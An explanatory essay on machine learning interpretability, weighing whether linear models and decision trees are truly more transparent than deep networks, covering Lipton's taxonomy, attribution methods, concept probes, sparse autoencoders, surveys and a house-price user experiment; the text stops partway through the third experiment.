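# Interpretability of deep learning models, and whether simpler models are more transparent

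## What it means for a model to be interpretable

In machine learning, interpretability is the degree to which people can understand how a model works or why it gave a particular output. Interest in it grew as models began to influence who gets a loan, which scans go to a specialist and who leaves prison early. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) reported more than 20,000 publications on the subject from the previous five years, and little agreement about what the word meant. A recurring opinion in this literature is that deep neural networks are black boxes, while simpler models such as linear formulas and decision trees are transparent.

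### Models small and large

A model is a function: numbers go in and a number comes out. Its form leaves some quantities open, called parameters, and training is the procedure that sets them. Take an invented formula for the monthly rent of a flat:

rent = 200 + 12 × (floor area in square metres) − 30 × (kilometres from the centre)

Suppose a model predicts a flat's rent as 200 + 12 × area − 30 × distance, with area in square metres and distance in kilometres from the city centre. Area and distance are the features, and 200, 12 and −30 are the parameters. A computer finds the parameters from a few hundred flats with known rents, usually by minimising the sum of the squared differences between predicted and known rents. For a flat of 50 square metres, four kilometres from the centre, the formula gives 200 + 600 − 120 = 680. Anyone can check this by hand, and can also see that an extra square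 metre adds 12 to every flat's predicted rent.

A neural network is the same kind of object. It computes weighted sums of its inputs, applies a simple nonlinear function to each sum, and passes the results to the next layer, which does the same, and so on to the output. No single step is much harder than the rent formula. But a large network has billions of parameters. Reading a billion of them aloud at one per second would take nearly 32 years, and the reader still wouldn't know what any one of them was for, because its effect on the output depends on so many of the others.

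### Transparency and post-hoc explanation

Much of the vocabulary for this contrast comes from a short workshop paper, Zachary Lipton's *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016). Lipton noticed that researchers repeatedly called their models interpretable without defining the term, and concluded that it covered several distinct ideas. He sorted them into two groups, transparency and post-hoc explanations. Transparency concerns how the model itself works. A post-hoc explanation is an account of a trained model's output that a separate method produces afterwards.

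Unlike the rent formula, a network that classifies tumours is not transparent, but a post-hoc method can show the doctor the earlier tumours that are closest to the new one in the network's internal representation. A saliency map, another post-hoc method, marks the pixels that would change the output most if they were altered. These methods are appealing in large part because they leave the model unchanged and so don't reduce its accuracy.

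Post-hoc explanations may be unfaithful, meaning that they don't match what the model actually computes. Lipton describes a system in which one model chooses the moves in a game and a second model, trained on explanations that human players once gave, puts the strategy into words. Those words can be plausible and still have little to do with how the first model chose. A saliency map is also limited because it holds for only one image, and changing a single pixel may make the map look quite different. A coefficient in a linear model, by contrast, applies to every input. Lipton adds that people are interpretable only in the post-hoc sense, since they readily explain their decisions but nobody can read those decisions off their brains. He also concedes that the line between transparency and post-hoc interpretability is not sharp.

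### Three levels of transparency

Transparency itself comes in three forms in Lipton's scheme, which concern the whole model, its parts and its training.

A model has *simulatability* if a person can take the input and the parameters and, in reasonable time, step through every calculation that leads to the output. The rent formula meets this definition easily. A decision tree, which is a branching series of yes-or-no questions, may meet it only in part. A full tree twenty questions deep has over a million endpoints, but any one case passes through only twenty questions, so a person can follow a single case but can't examine the whole tree. Lipton therefore suggests two kinds of simulatability, one based on the size of the model and the other on the work needed for a single prediction. Researchers still design experiments around the idea. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), a comparison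 of readable models, limits the depth of its trees to keep them simulatable.

*Decomposability* means that each input, parameter and calculation has a meaning that a person can state. For example, one node of a medical decision tree might read "diastolic blood pressure over 150", which a doctor would understand. This requires the inputs themselves to be meaningful. *Fairness-Aware and Interpretable Policy Learning* (2025) points out that when a tree assigns people to treatments using variables transformed beyond recognition, its thresholds may mean nothing to a human decision maker, even if the tree is simple.

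Owen Shen's *Interpretability in Machine Learning*, published in The Gradient, examines simple models trained on MNIST, a standard collection of small images of handwritten digits. Shen first trained a linear classifier, which has one weight per pixel for each digit. A single weight, such as −0.038 on a pixel near the edge, means almost nothing by itself, but arranging the weights as a picture revealed the rough outline of a 0 or a 3. He then trained decision trees on five easily described features, including average brightness and the number of corners. A tree three questions deep classified 33% of its training images correctly. A tree of the same depth trained on raw pixel values reached 50%, but it was unclear why it split on those particular pixels. These were quick demonstrations, but they show that using features people understand can reduce accuracy.

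*Algorithmic transparency* concerns the training procedure. For the rent formula, the squared error has a single lowest point, provided that no feature duplicates the others. Anyone who fits the formula to the same data therefore gets the same three numbers, and this is provably true for new data too. Deep networks have no such guarantee. Many different settings of their parameters perform about equally well, and *On Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (2020), a survey, cites this lack of a unique solution as a reason they are less transparent.

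### What people want it for

Interpretability matters because accuracy on test data doesn't tell people everything they need to know, though sometimes it nearly does. Doshi-Velez and Kim name postal code sorting and aircraft collision avoidance as systems that need no explanation, either because errors have minor consequences or because long use has shown that the system works. In their view, people need explanations when the formal problem leaves out something they care about and cannot easily write down.

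Trust is the reason people give most readily for wanting interpretable models, and the vaguest. If it means confidence that a model performs well, a good test score provides it without interpretability. Lipton offers a more useful meaning, which is whether a person is comfortable handing over control. That depends on which cases the model gets wrong as well as how many. Relying on a model is no worse than relying on people if it fails only where they also fail, but a model that fails on cases they would have got right needs a supervisor who knows which cases those are.

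Finding a model's errors requires knowing the criterion it has learned. The 2018 version of *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* describes a hypothetical set of photographs in which basketballs are the only orange objects. A classifier trained on it might label everything orange a basketball and still score well on test photographs from the same source. Someone would need to know that the classifier relies on colour to expect it to mislabel an orange.

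A scientist may want only causal knowledge, such as which genes affect a drug response or whether smoking causes cancer, and have no interest in the model itself. A trained model captures associations, so examining it can at most provide hypotheses to test by experiment.

People who are checking a model for fairness want to know whether its decisions across all cases depend on race or another protected characteristic. Doshi-Velez and Kim call this a global need, in contrast to the local need of a person who wants the reason for one decision.

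That person may want to contest the decision, and European law is now fairly specific about what they must be told. An Austrian mobile operator refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because an automated assessment had rated the customer's credit as too weak. According to *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release from the EU's Court of Justice, the customer has a right to learn which personal data went into the assessment and how they were used. It may be appropriate to state how far different data would have changed the result. Handing over the algorithm is not enough, and according to Mondaq's *CJEU issues judgment on balancing the right of access*, neither is a detailed description of every step. Yet a simulatable model offers exactly that, a formula and its steps. The judges had complex formulas in mind, and the rent formula comes close to being an explanation in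 itself. Still, someone who can follow a calculation may not know what to dispute. The EU's AI Act comes closer to addressing this. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, people affected by certain high-risk systems have a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision.

These purposes can conflict even when the model is linear. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) compares two kinds of feature attribution, a score meant to measure how much each input feature mattered to the output. Both are based on the Shapley value, a rule in game theory for dividing a joint gain among players. The interventional kind ignores correlations between features. For a linear model, it equals the feature's weight times the difference between the feature's value and its average, so a feature that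 the model does not use scores zero. The observational kind takes the correlations into account and spreads credit among related features, including ones the model does not use.

Chen and colleagues found that interventional attributions worked better for loan applicants, while observational attributions worked better for gene discovery. In the loan test, they trained a logistic regression, a linear model whose output is a probability, to predict default on real loans. For each applicant, they ranked the features by attribution and set up to ten of them, one after another, to the average value. The predicted risk of default fell much further under the interventional ranking. In the gene test, they took expression data for 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients, simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of the genes plus noise, and fitted a sparse linear model, one whose training pushes many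 weights to zero. The observational ranking recovered more of the 40 genes. Both tests are artificial, since real applicants cannot set their age to the average and the drug response was simulated, but the simulation made it possible to check the rankings against the genes known to affect the response.

A third example from the same work is relevant to fairness. A linear model predicted five-year mortality from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, without access to body mass index. Body mass index necessarily had an interventional score of zero, but its observational score was nonzero because it correlates with features the model used. If the missing feature were race, someone who read only the weights would not see that race was correlated with those features.

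Suresh, Gomez and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond Expertise and Roles*, coded 58 papers on interpretability and found that people's needs cut across their roles. Lawyers and activists may want to contest a decision as much as the person it concerns, and people without technical training may spot errors that developers miss. *GFGE* (2026), which proposes a common framework for explanation methods, concludes from this that neither a transparent model nor a plausible post-hoc explanation automatically meets the recipient's need.

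### The argument for simple models

The case for simple models nevertheless has an intuitive pull. Laid out in steps, it runs:

1. People can read a simple model.
2. Whoever can read a model understands it.
3. Whoever understands a model can check it and correct it.
4. So people can rely on simple models more safely.

Each step has recent or well-known support. *A Step Towards Inherently Interpretable Causal Machine Learning Models For Decision Support* (2026) calls linear regression the simplest inherently interpretable model. *Towards the Formalization of a Trustworthy AI for Mining Interpretable Models* (2025) treats reading a linear model as understanding it, calling the model "directly interpretable" because each weight quantifies what its feature contributes. Doshi-Velez and Kim describe the third step as the usual hope that if a system can explain its reasoning, people can verify whether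 the reasoning is sound. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues for the conclusion in high-stakes decisions, where she wants readable models instead of black boxes with explanations added.

Lipton argued that linear models, rule lists and decision trees are not intrinsically interpretable, because any of them can become too large for a person to understand. A linear text classifier with a weight for each of 50,000 words is too large for anyone to grasp as a whole, while a person with a calculator can work through a neural network with two inputs, three hidden units and one output, which has 13 parameters. *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (2020) similarly argues that each rule in a model may be simple, but nobody can work through a very large number of them mentally.

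His second objection was about the inputs. To match a deep network's accuracy, a linear model often needs heavily engineered features, while the network works on nearly raw data that a person can recognise. The linear model is then still algorithmically transparent but no longer decomposable. Even with plain features, its weights are fragile. For example, the weight linking vaccination to flu risk can be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity.

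This weakens the practical advice less than it may seem to, since few people choose between a 50,000-word linear model and a 13-parameter network. On the same inputs, the linear model is normally smaller, and each of its weights has one fixed role. The 13-parameter network is simulatable, but it is hard to say what a weight into its second hidden unit means. This also counts against *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019), a survey that treats every simulatable model as decomposable. Lipton called the algorithmic transparency of linear models uncontroversial and granted that they had the better record in the study of nature, though he knew of no theoretical reason for it. He was still right that linear models are not *strictly* more interpretable than deep networks.

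Lipton (2017), in *The Doctor Just Won't Accept That!*, argued that a linear model is interpretable in the sense of being simple, but "decidedly not" in the sense of explaining what dynamics in the world it depends on, because it is no better than a network at telling an essential correlation from a spurious one. An interpretable model is not necessarily safe either. The American credit-scoring company FICO chose logistic regression partly for its interpretability, but borrowers still game the scores, for instance by asking for higher credit limits while they spend as before. Lipton also warned that winning a doctor's confidence with a transparent model may not be worth it if a more accurate model would have served the patients better.

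We therefore can't tell much about how interpretable a model is from whether it is linear or deep. That depends on what a person can understand by inspecting the model, what that inspection leaves out, and whether it helps them predict the next output, find and fix a mistake, or learn something about the world.

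## What surveys of deep network interpretability have found

Few people can keep up with the research on interpreting deep networks, so most know it through surveys, which sort the methods and list unsolved problems. Most surveys also mention simple models in passing, nearly always as the interpretable ones, and their evidence for that is worth checking.

### The first general surveys

*A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues, 2018) grouped the methods of the time under four problems. A bank that uses a neural network to decide on loans could face all four. An auditor may want a readable model that imitates the network for all applicants. A refused applicant wants the reason for one decision, and a developer may only want to see how the output changes as income rises. The bank could also train a readable model to use instead of the network.

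The surveys evaluate imitations like the auditor's by their fidelity, the share of cases in which the imitation gives the same output as the network. A decision tree that agrees with the network on 95 of 100 applicants has a fidelity of 95%, even if the network was wrong about half of the applicants.

*Explaining Explanations* (Gilpin, Bau and colleagues, 2018) classifies explanations by what they explain. Some explain processing, or why a particular input led to a particular output, much like the trace of a running program. Others explain representation, or what information the network holds at some point along the way. Designers have also trained a few networks to produce explanations themselves.

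Gilpin and colleagues also distinguished an explanation's interpretability from its completeness. An explanation is interpretable if a person can understand it, and complete if it describes the system accurately enough for the person to anticipate what the system will do. ResNet, a popular image classifier, has about 50 million parameters and performs some 10 billion operations on each picture. A printout of all of them would be complete but too long for anyone to use, while a one-line summary would be easy to understand but little help in predicting what the network will do. Gilpin and colleagues therefore want researchers to evaluate a method at several levels of detail.

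Surveys also warn that people who rate explanations tend to prefer simple ones, which can lead researchers to build persuasive systems instead of transparent ones. The warning applies to simple models too, since a reader may like a short formula without knowing where it goes wrong.

*A Survey on Neural Network Interpretability* (Zhang, Tiňo and colleagues, 2020) defines interpretability as the ability to provide explanations in terms people understand, ideally as if-then rules. It ranks explanations from most to least explanatory: rules, accounts of what hidden neurons respond to, attributions, and examples. Under its definition, a very deep decision tree is interpretable, and so is a linear model with thousands of weights, provided that the inputs are meaningful. The survey compares such models to the source code of the Linux operating system, which it also calls interpretable even though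 it might overwhelm a developer.

The comparison with Linux is weaker evidence that large decision trees are interpretable than it seems. Programmers divided Linux into parts with names, comments and separate functions, so a developer can look up the relevant part. A training procedure chooses a tree's splits to reduce error, and nobody assigns a function to each level.

Li, Xiong and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Deep Learning*, distinguished interpretability, which is a property of a model, from an interpretation, which comes from an algorithm run on the model. Earlier surveys had blurred the two. The algorithm may itself be untrustworthy, and the methods that Guidotti and colleagues reviewed offered little help in checking it. Guidotti and colleagues found no agreement on what an explanation is, no real experiment on how long people need to understand one, and no serious attempt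 to measure how comprehensible one is. Researchers mostly just counted the parts of the explanation.

### Surveys of inner structure

From about 2022, several surveys focused on what happens inside the network. In *Toward Transparent AI*, Räuker, Ho and colleagues (2022) reviewed more than 300 works and sorted them by the part of the network they explain, such as individual weights, neurons, subnetworks or the patterns of activity in a layer. They called interpretability research largely unproductive, and asked for tools that engineers could use to find and fix faults and for benchmarks to compare those tools.

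Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, reviewed mechanistic interpretability, a younger branch of this work that tries to find the computations inside a trained network that produce its behaviour. They treated scale as a central difficulty, because much of the detailed work required people to examine small models by hand. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, concluded that the methods still needed conceptual and practical improvements before they could deliver most of the hoped-for benefits.

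More recent surveys also cover large language models and systems that combine images with text. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, a January 2025 review by Fuseini Mumuni and Alhassan Mumuni (not the 2019 survey with the same main title), covers models from linear models to language models and ends by calling reliable metrics a crucial missing piece. Wan, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition*, found the same complaint in earlier general surveys. They also note that research on image classifiers has mostly examined the last layers, where recognisable concepts are more likely to appear, and that work on the rest of the network is at an early stage.

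### Feature attribution

Occlusion is the easiest attribution method to understand. A researcher covers one patch of a photograph, runs the network again, and notes how far its confidence falls. Repeating this for every patch produces a map of the photograph, coloured by the size of the fall. If a network is 92% confident that a photograph shows a wolf, but only 40% confident once a grey square covers the snow, the map will show that it relied on the snow. Guidotti and colleagues mention a real classifier that used snow to tell wolves from huskies.

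Occlusion needs one run for each patch, while gradient methods need only one pass back through the network to calculate how much a tiny change in each pixel would change the output. A third method, LIME, works for any kind of model. It makes many altered copies of the input, collects the model's output for each, and fits a small linear model to the results, with copies closer to the original counting for more. The weights of this linear model are the explanation. LIME therefore relies on people being able to interpret a linear model, which is part of the claim in dispute.

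In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether saliency maps reflect what image classifiers have learned. They replaced the trained weights with random numbers, starting at the output and working back towards the input. A faithful map should change as the learned weights are removed. Maps made from plain gradients did change, but maps from guided backpropagation, a popular variant with sharper pictures, hardly changed while only the upper layers were random. The guided backpropagation maps had looked convincing because they mostly traced edges in the photograph.

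A method can pass this test and still be wrong about a particular image. Gilpin and colleagues describe a more demanding check, which uses occlusion to measure how much each part of an image affects the output and then compares the method's map with those measurements. This check is slow and also flawed, because a photograph with a grey square in it is unlike anything the network saw in training.

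Attribution methods are still widely used. Mumuni and Mumuni report that popular gradient-based maps often miss relevant regions or highlight the background. They still consider a precise enough map sufficient for many purposes, such as drawing a radiologist's attention to a hard-to-see spot on an X-ray. The radiologist then judges the spot, so an error in the map does less harm than it would if the map had to justify the diagnosis. Stefan Haufe and colleagues object more fundamentally that attribution methods can give high scores to features unrelated to the target.

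### Concept probes

A map of pixels shows which parts of an image influenced a network's output but not what the network detected there. Concept probes test whether the network represents something that people have a word for, such as stripes. A researcher collects photographs of striped things and of random things, feeds both to the network, and records the activations, which are the numbers that one of its layers computes. The researcher then trains a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations. The direction from the random activations towards the striped ones is called a concept activation vector.

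The researcher then takes a photo of a zebra, moves its activations slightly in the direction of stripes, and calculates whether the network becomes more confident that the photo shows a zebra. Without this step, the probe would only show that the layer contains information about stripes, which the network might never use.

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2018) tested the method in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* by training networks whose reasons they could check. They captioned the training pictures with the class name, and made the captions less reliable for some networks than for others. A network could learn to use the caption or the object. When the researchers removed the captions, the networks that had relied on them became less accurate. The concept scores for captions and objects closely matched these results. The researchers also showed people saliency maps of the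 same networks and asked whether the caption or the object had mattered more. People answered correctly 52% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

This is good evidence for concept probes, but it comes from a favourable case. Captions are easy to define and remove. With an ordinary network, nobody knows the right answer in advance, and a probe only detects concepts that someone thought to look for.

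Probes have since helped researchers learn from models, which few other methods have done. The position paper *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) cites work in which researchers used concept vectors to extract new chess ideas from the program AlphaZero and taught them to grandmasters. Other researchers build named concepts into a network from the start.

### Explanation by example

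Another way to explain an output is to point to the training examples behind it. The direct way to find them is to delete one example, retrain the model and see what changes. With 60,000 training examples that means training the model 60,000 times. Influence functions estimate the result without retraining. If z is the deleted example and t the case to be explained, the estimated change in the model's error on t is

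(1/n) × ∇L(t)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here n is the number of training examples. The gradients ∇L(t) and ∇L(z) describe how the error on each case changes with the parameters, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the training error, which describes how sharply that error curves around the trained parameters. An example has a large influence if deleting it would shift the parameters in a direction that substantially changes the error on t.

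*Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) compared influence-function estimates with the results of actual retraining on images of handwritten digits. The two matched almost perfectly for logistic regression and had a correlation of 0.86 for a convolutional network, the usual kind for images. That network had only 2,616 parameters, because repeated retraining takes a lot of computation, so the result is weak evidence about networks with billions.

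The gap between these two results is evidence in favour of simple models. The formula assumes that the error has a single lowest point, which is true of logistic regression with the usual small penalty on large weights, but not of deep networks. Algorithmic transparency therefore makes an explanation more accurate here.

Zhang and colleagues ranked examples last in explanatory power, but examples have worked fairly well in practice. Although they may give a poor account of how a network reasons, developers can remove harmful ones from the training data. Orgad and colleagues report that Koh and Liang used influence functions to find mislabelled training data and improve a model's accuracy. A 2025 robotics project used influence functions to discard harmful demonstrations and reached state-of-the-art results with 33% of the original data.

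### Sparse autoencoders

Mechanistic methods start from the observation that a single neuron in a language model often responds to several unrelated things, so examining one neuron reveals little. A common hypothesis is that the network has more features to represent than it has neurons, so it spreads each feature across many neurons.

A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that tries to undo the mixing. It takes the activations h of one layer and rewrites them as a sum:

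h ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Each d is a fixed direction, each f measures how strongly that direction is present, and b is a constant. Training makes the sum as close to h as possible while keeping nearly all the f's at zero for any given input. Researchers then collect the texts in which, say, f₂ is large. If all the texts are about bridges, they label f₂ "bridges". To test the label, they can increase f₂ by hand and see whether the model starts to write about bridges.

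Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, trained an autoencoder with 16 million features on activations from GPT-4. When they replaced the original activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction, GPT-4 predicted text only about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computation. The reconstruction had evidently lost a good deal of information that GPT-4 uses, so even if researchers labeled every feature correctly, they would be describing a noticeably worse model.

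Size is a problem here as well, since nobody can take in 16 million features, even if each of them is readable alone.

According to Orgad and colleagues, the benchmark AxBench (2025) showed that prompting and fine-tuning often steer language models better than interpretability methods do. Many mechanistic studies also examine only how a model picks its next word, while real use involves long answers. However, Anthropic examined internal activations in a 2025 safety audit of its model Claude, and newer benchmarks compare how well different methods find the components responsible for a behaviour. Some researchers have moved to what they call pragmatic interpretability, working on specific problems instead of trying to reverse-engineer the whole network.

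### How often researchers test explanations on people

An explanation can be faithful and still mean nothing to the person who receives it. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, tried to count how often researchers check for this. Working with a professional librarian, they searched Scopus, a large database of publications, for titles and abstracts with terms such as "explainable AI", "interpretable machine learning" or "XAI". They found 18,254 papers, excluding reviews, workshop papers and papers not in English.

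A narrower search kept only the 253 papers that also contained a phrase suggesting human evaluation. Three people scored each paper and judged that 128 included a human study, 109 did not, and 16 were off topic. The 128 papers are 0.7% of the 18,254 in the broader search.

The result depends on the wording of the narrower search, which looked for "human", "user" or a variant just before a word such as "experiment", "evaluation", "feedback" or "interview". The list did not include "study" or "participants", so the search would miss an abstract that describes "a user study with 60 participants" unless it also contained one of the listed phrases. It would likewise miss an abstract that says 12 cardiologists tried the system, or one that leaves the experiment to the body of the paper. All these errors lower the count.

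The total of 18,254 also probably includes papers that apply an existing attribution method to medical or farming data without proposing any new explanation, and it misses mechanistic work that never uses phrases like "explainable AI". The 0.7% figure is best read as a lower bound.

Suh and colleagues reply that even a tenfold error would raise the share to only 7%. That allowance may be too small, because they cite a review of 300 papers from leading AI conferences in which one in five had an evaluation with users, nearly thirty times 0.7%. In another review, of explanations for reinforcement learning, 17 of 25 papers had no user testing, so eight presumably did. Among 23 papers from a 2017 workshop, none had user testing. These are different populations of papers, and conference papers that propose new methods are more likely to include an experiment. Reading a random sample of the 18,001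 papers that the filter removed would show how many studies it missed.

In each of these counts, most papers had no test with users. The tests were often weak when they were done. Thirteen of the 128 papers didn't report how many people took part, and some relied on two or three experts. Others asked participants little more than whether they found the system explainable, or had them compare an explanation with an obviously bad alternative.

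One reason Suh and colleagues list for missing tests is that some papers claimed their method was explainable by design and therefore needed no human experiment. Those papers assumed that people could understand a simple, readable model and did not test whether they could.

### Where surveys place simple models

A familiar diagram in this literature plots models by accuracy and interpretability. It places linear models, decision trees and rule lists at the end with high interpretability and low accuracy, deep networks at the opposite end, and other models on a slope between them. Mumuni and Mumuni include a version in which rule sets, trees and linear models are the most interpretable families. *A Comprehensive Guide to Explainable AI* (Hsieh, Bi and colleagues, 2024) includes another and calls trees and linear regression "interpretable by nature". Wan and colleagues list the trade-off between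 performance and transparency among the points on which general surveys agree.

Many measurements support the accuracy half of the diagram, at least for hard tasks such as recognising objects, but very few support the interpretability half. Mumuni and Mumuni cite nothing for their ranking of model families. They cite three works for the trade-off itself, but one of these, *It's Just Not That Simple* (Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues, 2022), found that black-box models could be as explainable to people as the supposedly interpretable ones. The study used data from two areas of public policy and tested how well participants could anticipate a model's output and name its most important feature.

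Guidotti and colleagues also name trees, rules and linear models as the recognised interpretable kinds. They cite, among other sources, a position paper and an experiment that compared decision tables, trees and rules. Such an experiment can show which readable format works best, but it can't show how these formats compare with a neural network because it doesn't include one.

Researchers had no accepted measure of comprehensibility, so they used the size of the model, such as the depth of a tree or the number of nonzero weights. Small models are then more interpretable by definition. Wan and colleagues report that surveys agree on the trade-off and also agree that the field lacks unified metrics, but without such metrics the trade-off is hard to establish.

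The diagram looks plausible because nobody needs an experiment to know that a tree with four questions is easier to follow than ResNet. The comparisons practitioners actually have to make are harder, such as a tree with 400 leaves against a modest network, or a linear model with 2,000 correlated inputs against a tree. DeepRED, a method for converting deep networks into decision trees, shows how little a model's family determines its readability. Gilpin and colleagues report that DeepRED's trees are closely faithful to the network but can be quite large. Such a tree belongs to the most readable family in the diagram, yet it computes nearly the same function as a network from the least readable one.

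Mumuni and Mumuni qualify this picture. They note in their caption that simple models achieve competitive results on simpler problems, and concede in their chapter on linear models that correlated inputs undermine the interpretation of coefficients. They also report that networks built around named concepts have overtaken ordinary black boxes, which would contradict the slope, but the scores they give are less clear. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, the black box scores 76.1%. One concept-based method scores 79.3% with a more powerful underlying network, but only 72.2% with one closer to the black box's own.

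### Judging interpretability by what people do with it

Orgad and colleagues propose judging interpretability research by how actionable it is. Research is actionable if its insights about a model lead people to decisions that they would not otherwise have made and that serve a goal outside interpretability, such as better performance or safety. It scores higher the more concretely it specifies an action and the better it tests whether the action works. A remark that a finding "could inform safety research" scores low on both concreteness and testing.

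Researchers usually compare a new interpretability method with older ones. Orgad and colleagues propose a more demanding comparison, with whatever an engineer would otherwise do. For example, they would test whether a sparse autoencoder is better than a well-written prompt at getting a model to refuse dangerous requests. They would judge explanations meant for users by whether people make better or faster decisions with them, and the evidence so far suggests that people don't reliably do so.

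The right explanation also depends on who will act on it. A radiologist needs to know whether a diagnosis rests on clinically relevant features, and it does not help to learn that layers 7 and 9 interact. A developer trying to fix a fault may need that kind of information, but in more specific form.

By this standard, much of the field falls short. At a 2025 workshop devoted to actionable interpretability, 21.8% of submissions were described as insufficiently actionable by at least one reviewer. An earlier citation analysis found that interpretability papers mainly influence how other researchers think, and are rarely cited as the reason anyone changed how they train or build models. Orgad and colleagues partly blame incentives, since a paper can be accepted for a new method without any application, while reviewers may dismiss an application as mere engineering. Access is another obstacle,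 because most methods need a model's weights, which the companies with the most powerful models often keep private.

David Bau, a computer scientist who worked on the 2018 survey by Gilpin and colleagues, has argued for curiosity-driven research because nobody yet knows which techniques will turn out to be useful, and a field that rewards only immediate results may drop the ones it will need. Orgad and colleagues largely agree, and their own examples support his argument. A 2021 study described certain layers of language models as a kind of memory that matches patterns to stored content. The study recommended no action, but later researchers built on it to develop model editing, which changes a fact that a model has learned by adjusting a small part of its weights.

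Model editing also exposes a weakness in the proposal. Orgad and colleagues regard a successful application as evidence that an insight reflects how the model really works. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) examined the method that researchers had used to locate facts in a language model before editing them. The location it gave was almost no guide to which layer was best to edit, and editing could succeed in layers where the fact supposedly wasn't stored. Because the edits worked for reasons other than the explanation that had inspired them, usefulness and faithfulness need separate tests.

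Even so, the proposal requires a test that the favoured model could fail, which the accuracy-interpretability diagram lacks. Orgad and colleagues confine their argument to deep learning, but it doesn't depend on a model being deep. By the same standard, the rent formula deserves credit for its transparency only if people who can see its three parameters predict its outputs or catch its mistakes better than people who can't.

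## A house-price model shown to 3,800 people

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues at Microsoft Research ran this kind of test on a formula much like the one for rent. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), they asked 3,800 people to estimate what New York apartments had sold for, with help from a linear model. They argued that researchers can't measure interpretability directly and can only change things that might affect it, such as the number of features or whether the coefficients are visible, and then measure what people do. They preregistered their four experiments, recording their hypotheses before collecting any data.

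### The first experiment

The apartments were on Manhattan's Upper West Side. Participants saw eight features of each, including the numbers of bedrooms and bathrooms, the floor area, the maintenance fee and the distance to the subway. The smaller of two models used only two of these features:

price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

The larger model kept these three numbers and added weights for the other six features. The models were almost equally accurate and explained 82% of the variation in prices.

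The researchers recruited 1,250 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and randomly divided them into five groups of about 250. Four groups had a model with either two or eight features, and its coefficients were either visible or hidden. The fifth group had no model. The visible and hidden models used the same linear formula, so the experiment tested the effect of seeing a model's coefficients and did not compare a linear model with a neural network.

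After practising on ten apartments, participants worked through twelve new ones. For each, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then estimated the sale price themselves. The first ten of these had ordinary layouts. The last two had more bathrooms than bedrooms, and the researchers chose them because a model that adds $350,000 per bathroom would overprice them. Apartment 11 was real, with one bedroom and two bathrooms, and had sold for $649,000, but the two-feature model predicted $1.19 million. Apartment 12 was invented, with one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet, so the two-feature model gives 1,050,000 + 726,000 − 260,000 = $1,516,000. Participants saw predictions rounded to the nearest $100,000, and for apartment 12 both models' predictions rounded to $1.5 million.

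People who saw the two-feature model's coefficients were the best at guessing its predictions (p < 0.001, where p is the probability of a difference at least this large if the display had no effect). This supports the claim that people can simulate small transparent models. But people who saw all eight coefficients of the larger model guessed worse than any other group with a model, including those who saw no coefficients, though the researchers made this comparison only after seeing the data.

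Contrary to the second hypothesis, people didn't follow the clear two-feature model any more closely than the hidden eight-feature one on the ordinary apartments (p = 0.5). Following the model would have helped them, because it was on average more accurate than their own final estimates. However, the two models differed in both the number of features and the visibility of the coefficients. The paper's appendix separates these factors. Visible coefficients appear to have made people follow the model slightly less (p = 0.016), but the effect did not appear consistently in the later experiments.

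For apartment 12, people who saw the coefficients corrected the model's inflated price less than people who didn't (p = 0.003). The published analysis of variance implies a small difference, roughly $37,000 on a prediction of $1.5 million, and whether people saw the coefficients accounted for less than 1% of the variation in their answers. Still, the difference was in the opposite direction from what we would expect if transparency helped people catch mistakes.

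Apartment 11 is weaker evidence. The four groups with a model did not differ significantly in how far they moved from its prediction (p = 0.38). Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues also report that visible coefficients made people's price estimates for this apartment worse (p < 0.001). That is hard to reconcile with the first result, because an estimate between the sale price and the prediction gets closer to the prediction as it gets further from the sale price. People without a model did better on this apartment than people with one, although any model was better than none on ordinary apartments.

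### Why people missed the extra bathrooms

One possible explanation was that most Americans are unfamiliar with New York prices and so may not notice when one is absurd. For experiment 2, the researchers divided the prices by ten, to match typical American homes, and recruited 750 new people. The main results were the same. On apartment 12, people who saw the coefficients again stayed closer to the inflated prediction (p < 0.001), by about $7,000 on a price of about $150,000.

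Experiment 3, with 1,000 people, tested whether the researchers had measured "following" badly. A person whose final estimate is close to the model's may have moved towards it or may have been there from the start. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues therefore used a measure called weight of advice:

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |model's prediction − first estimate|

Someone who first estimates $900,000, sees a prediction of $1.1 million and settles on $1 million has a weight of advice of 0.5. The researchers collected all twelve first estimates before mentioning the model, so that it could not influence them. Weight of advice did not differ significantly between the clear two-feature model and the hidden eight-feature model (p = 0.2). Labeling the hidden model's predictions "Human Expert" instead of "Model" made no difference either.

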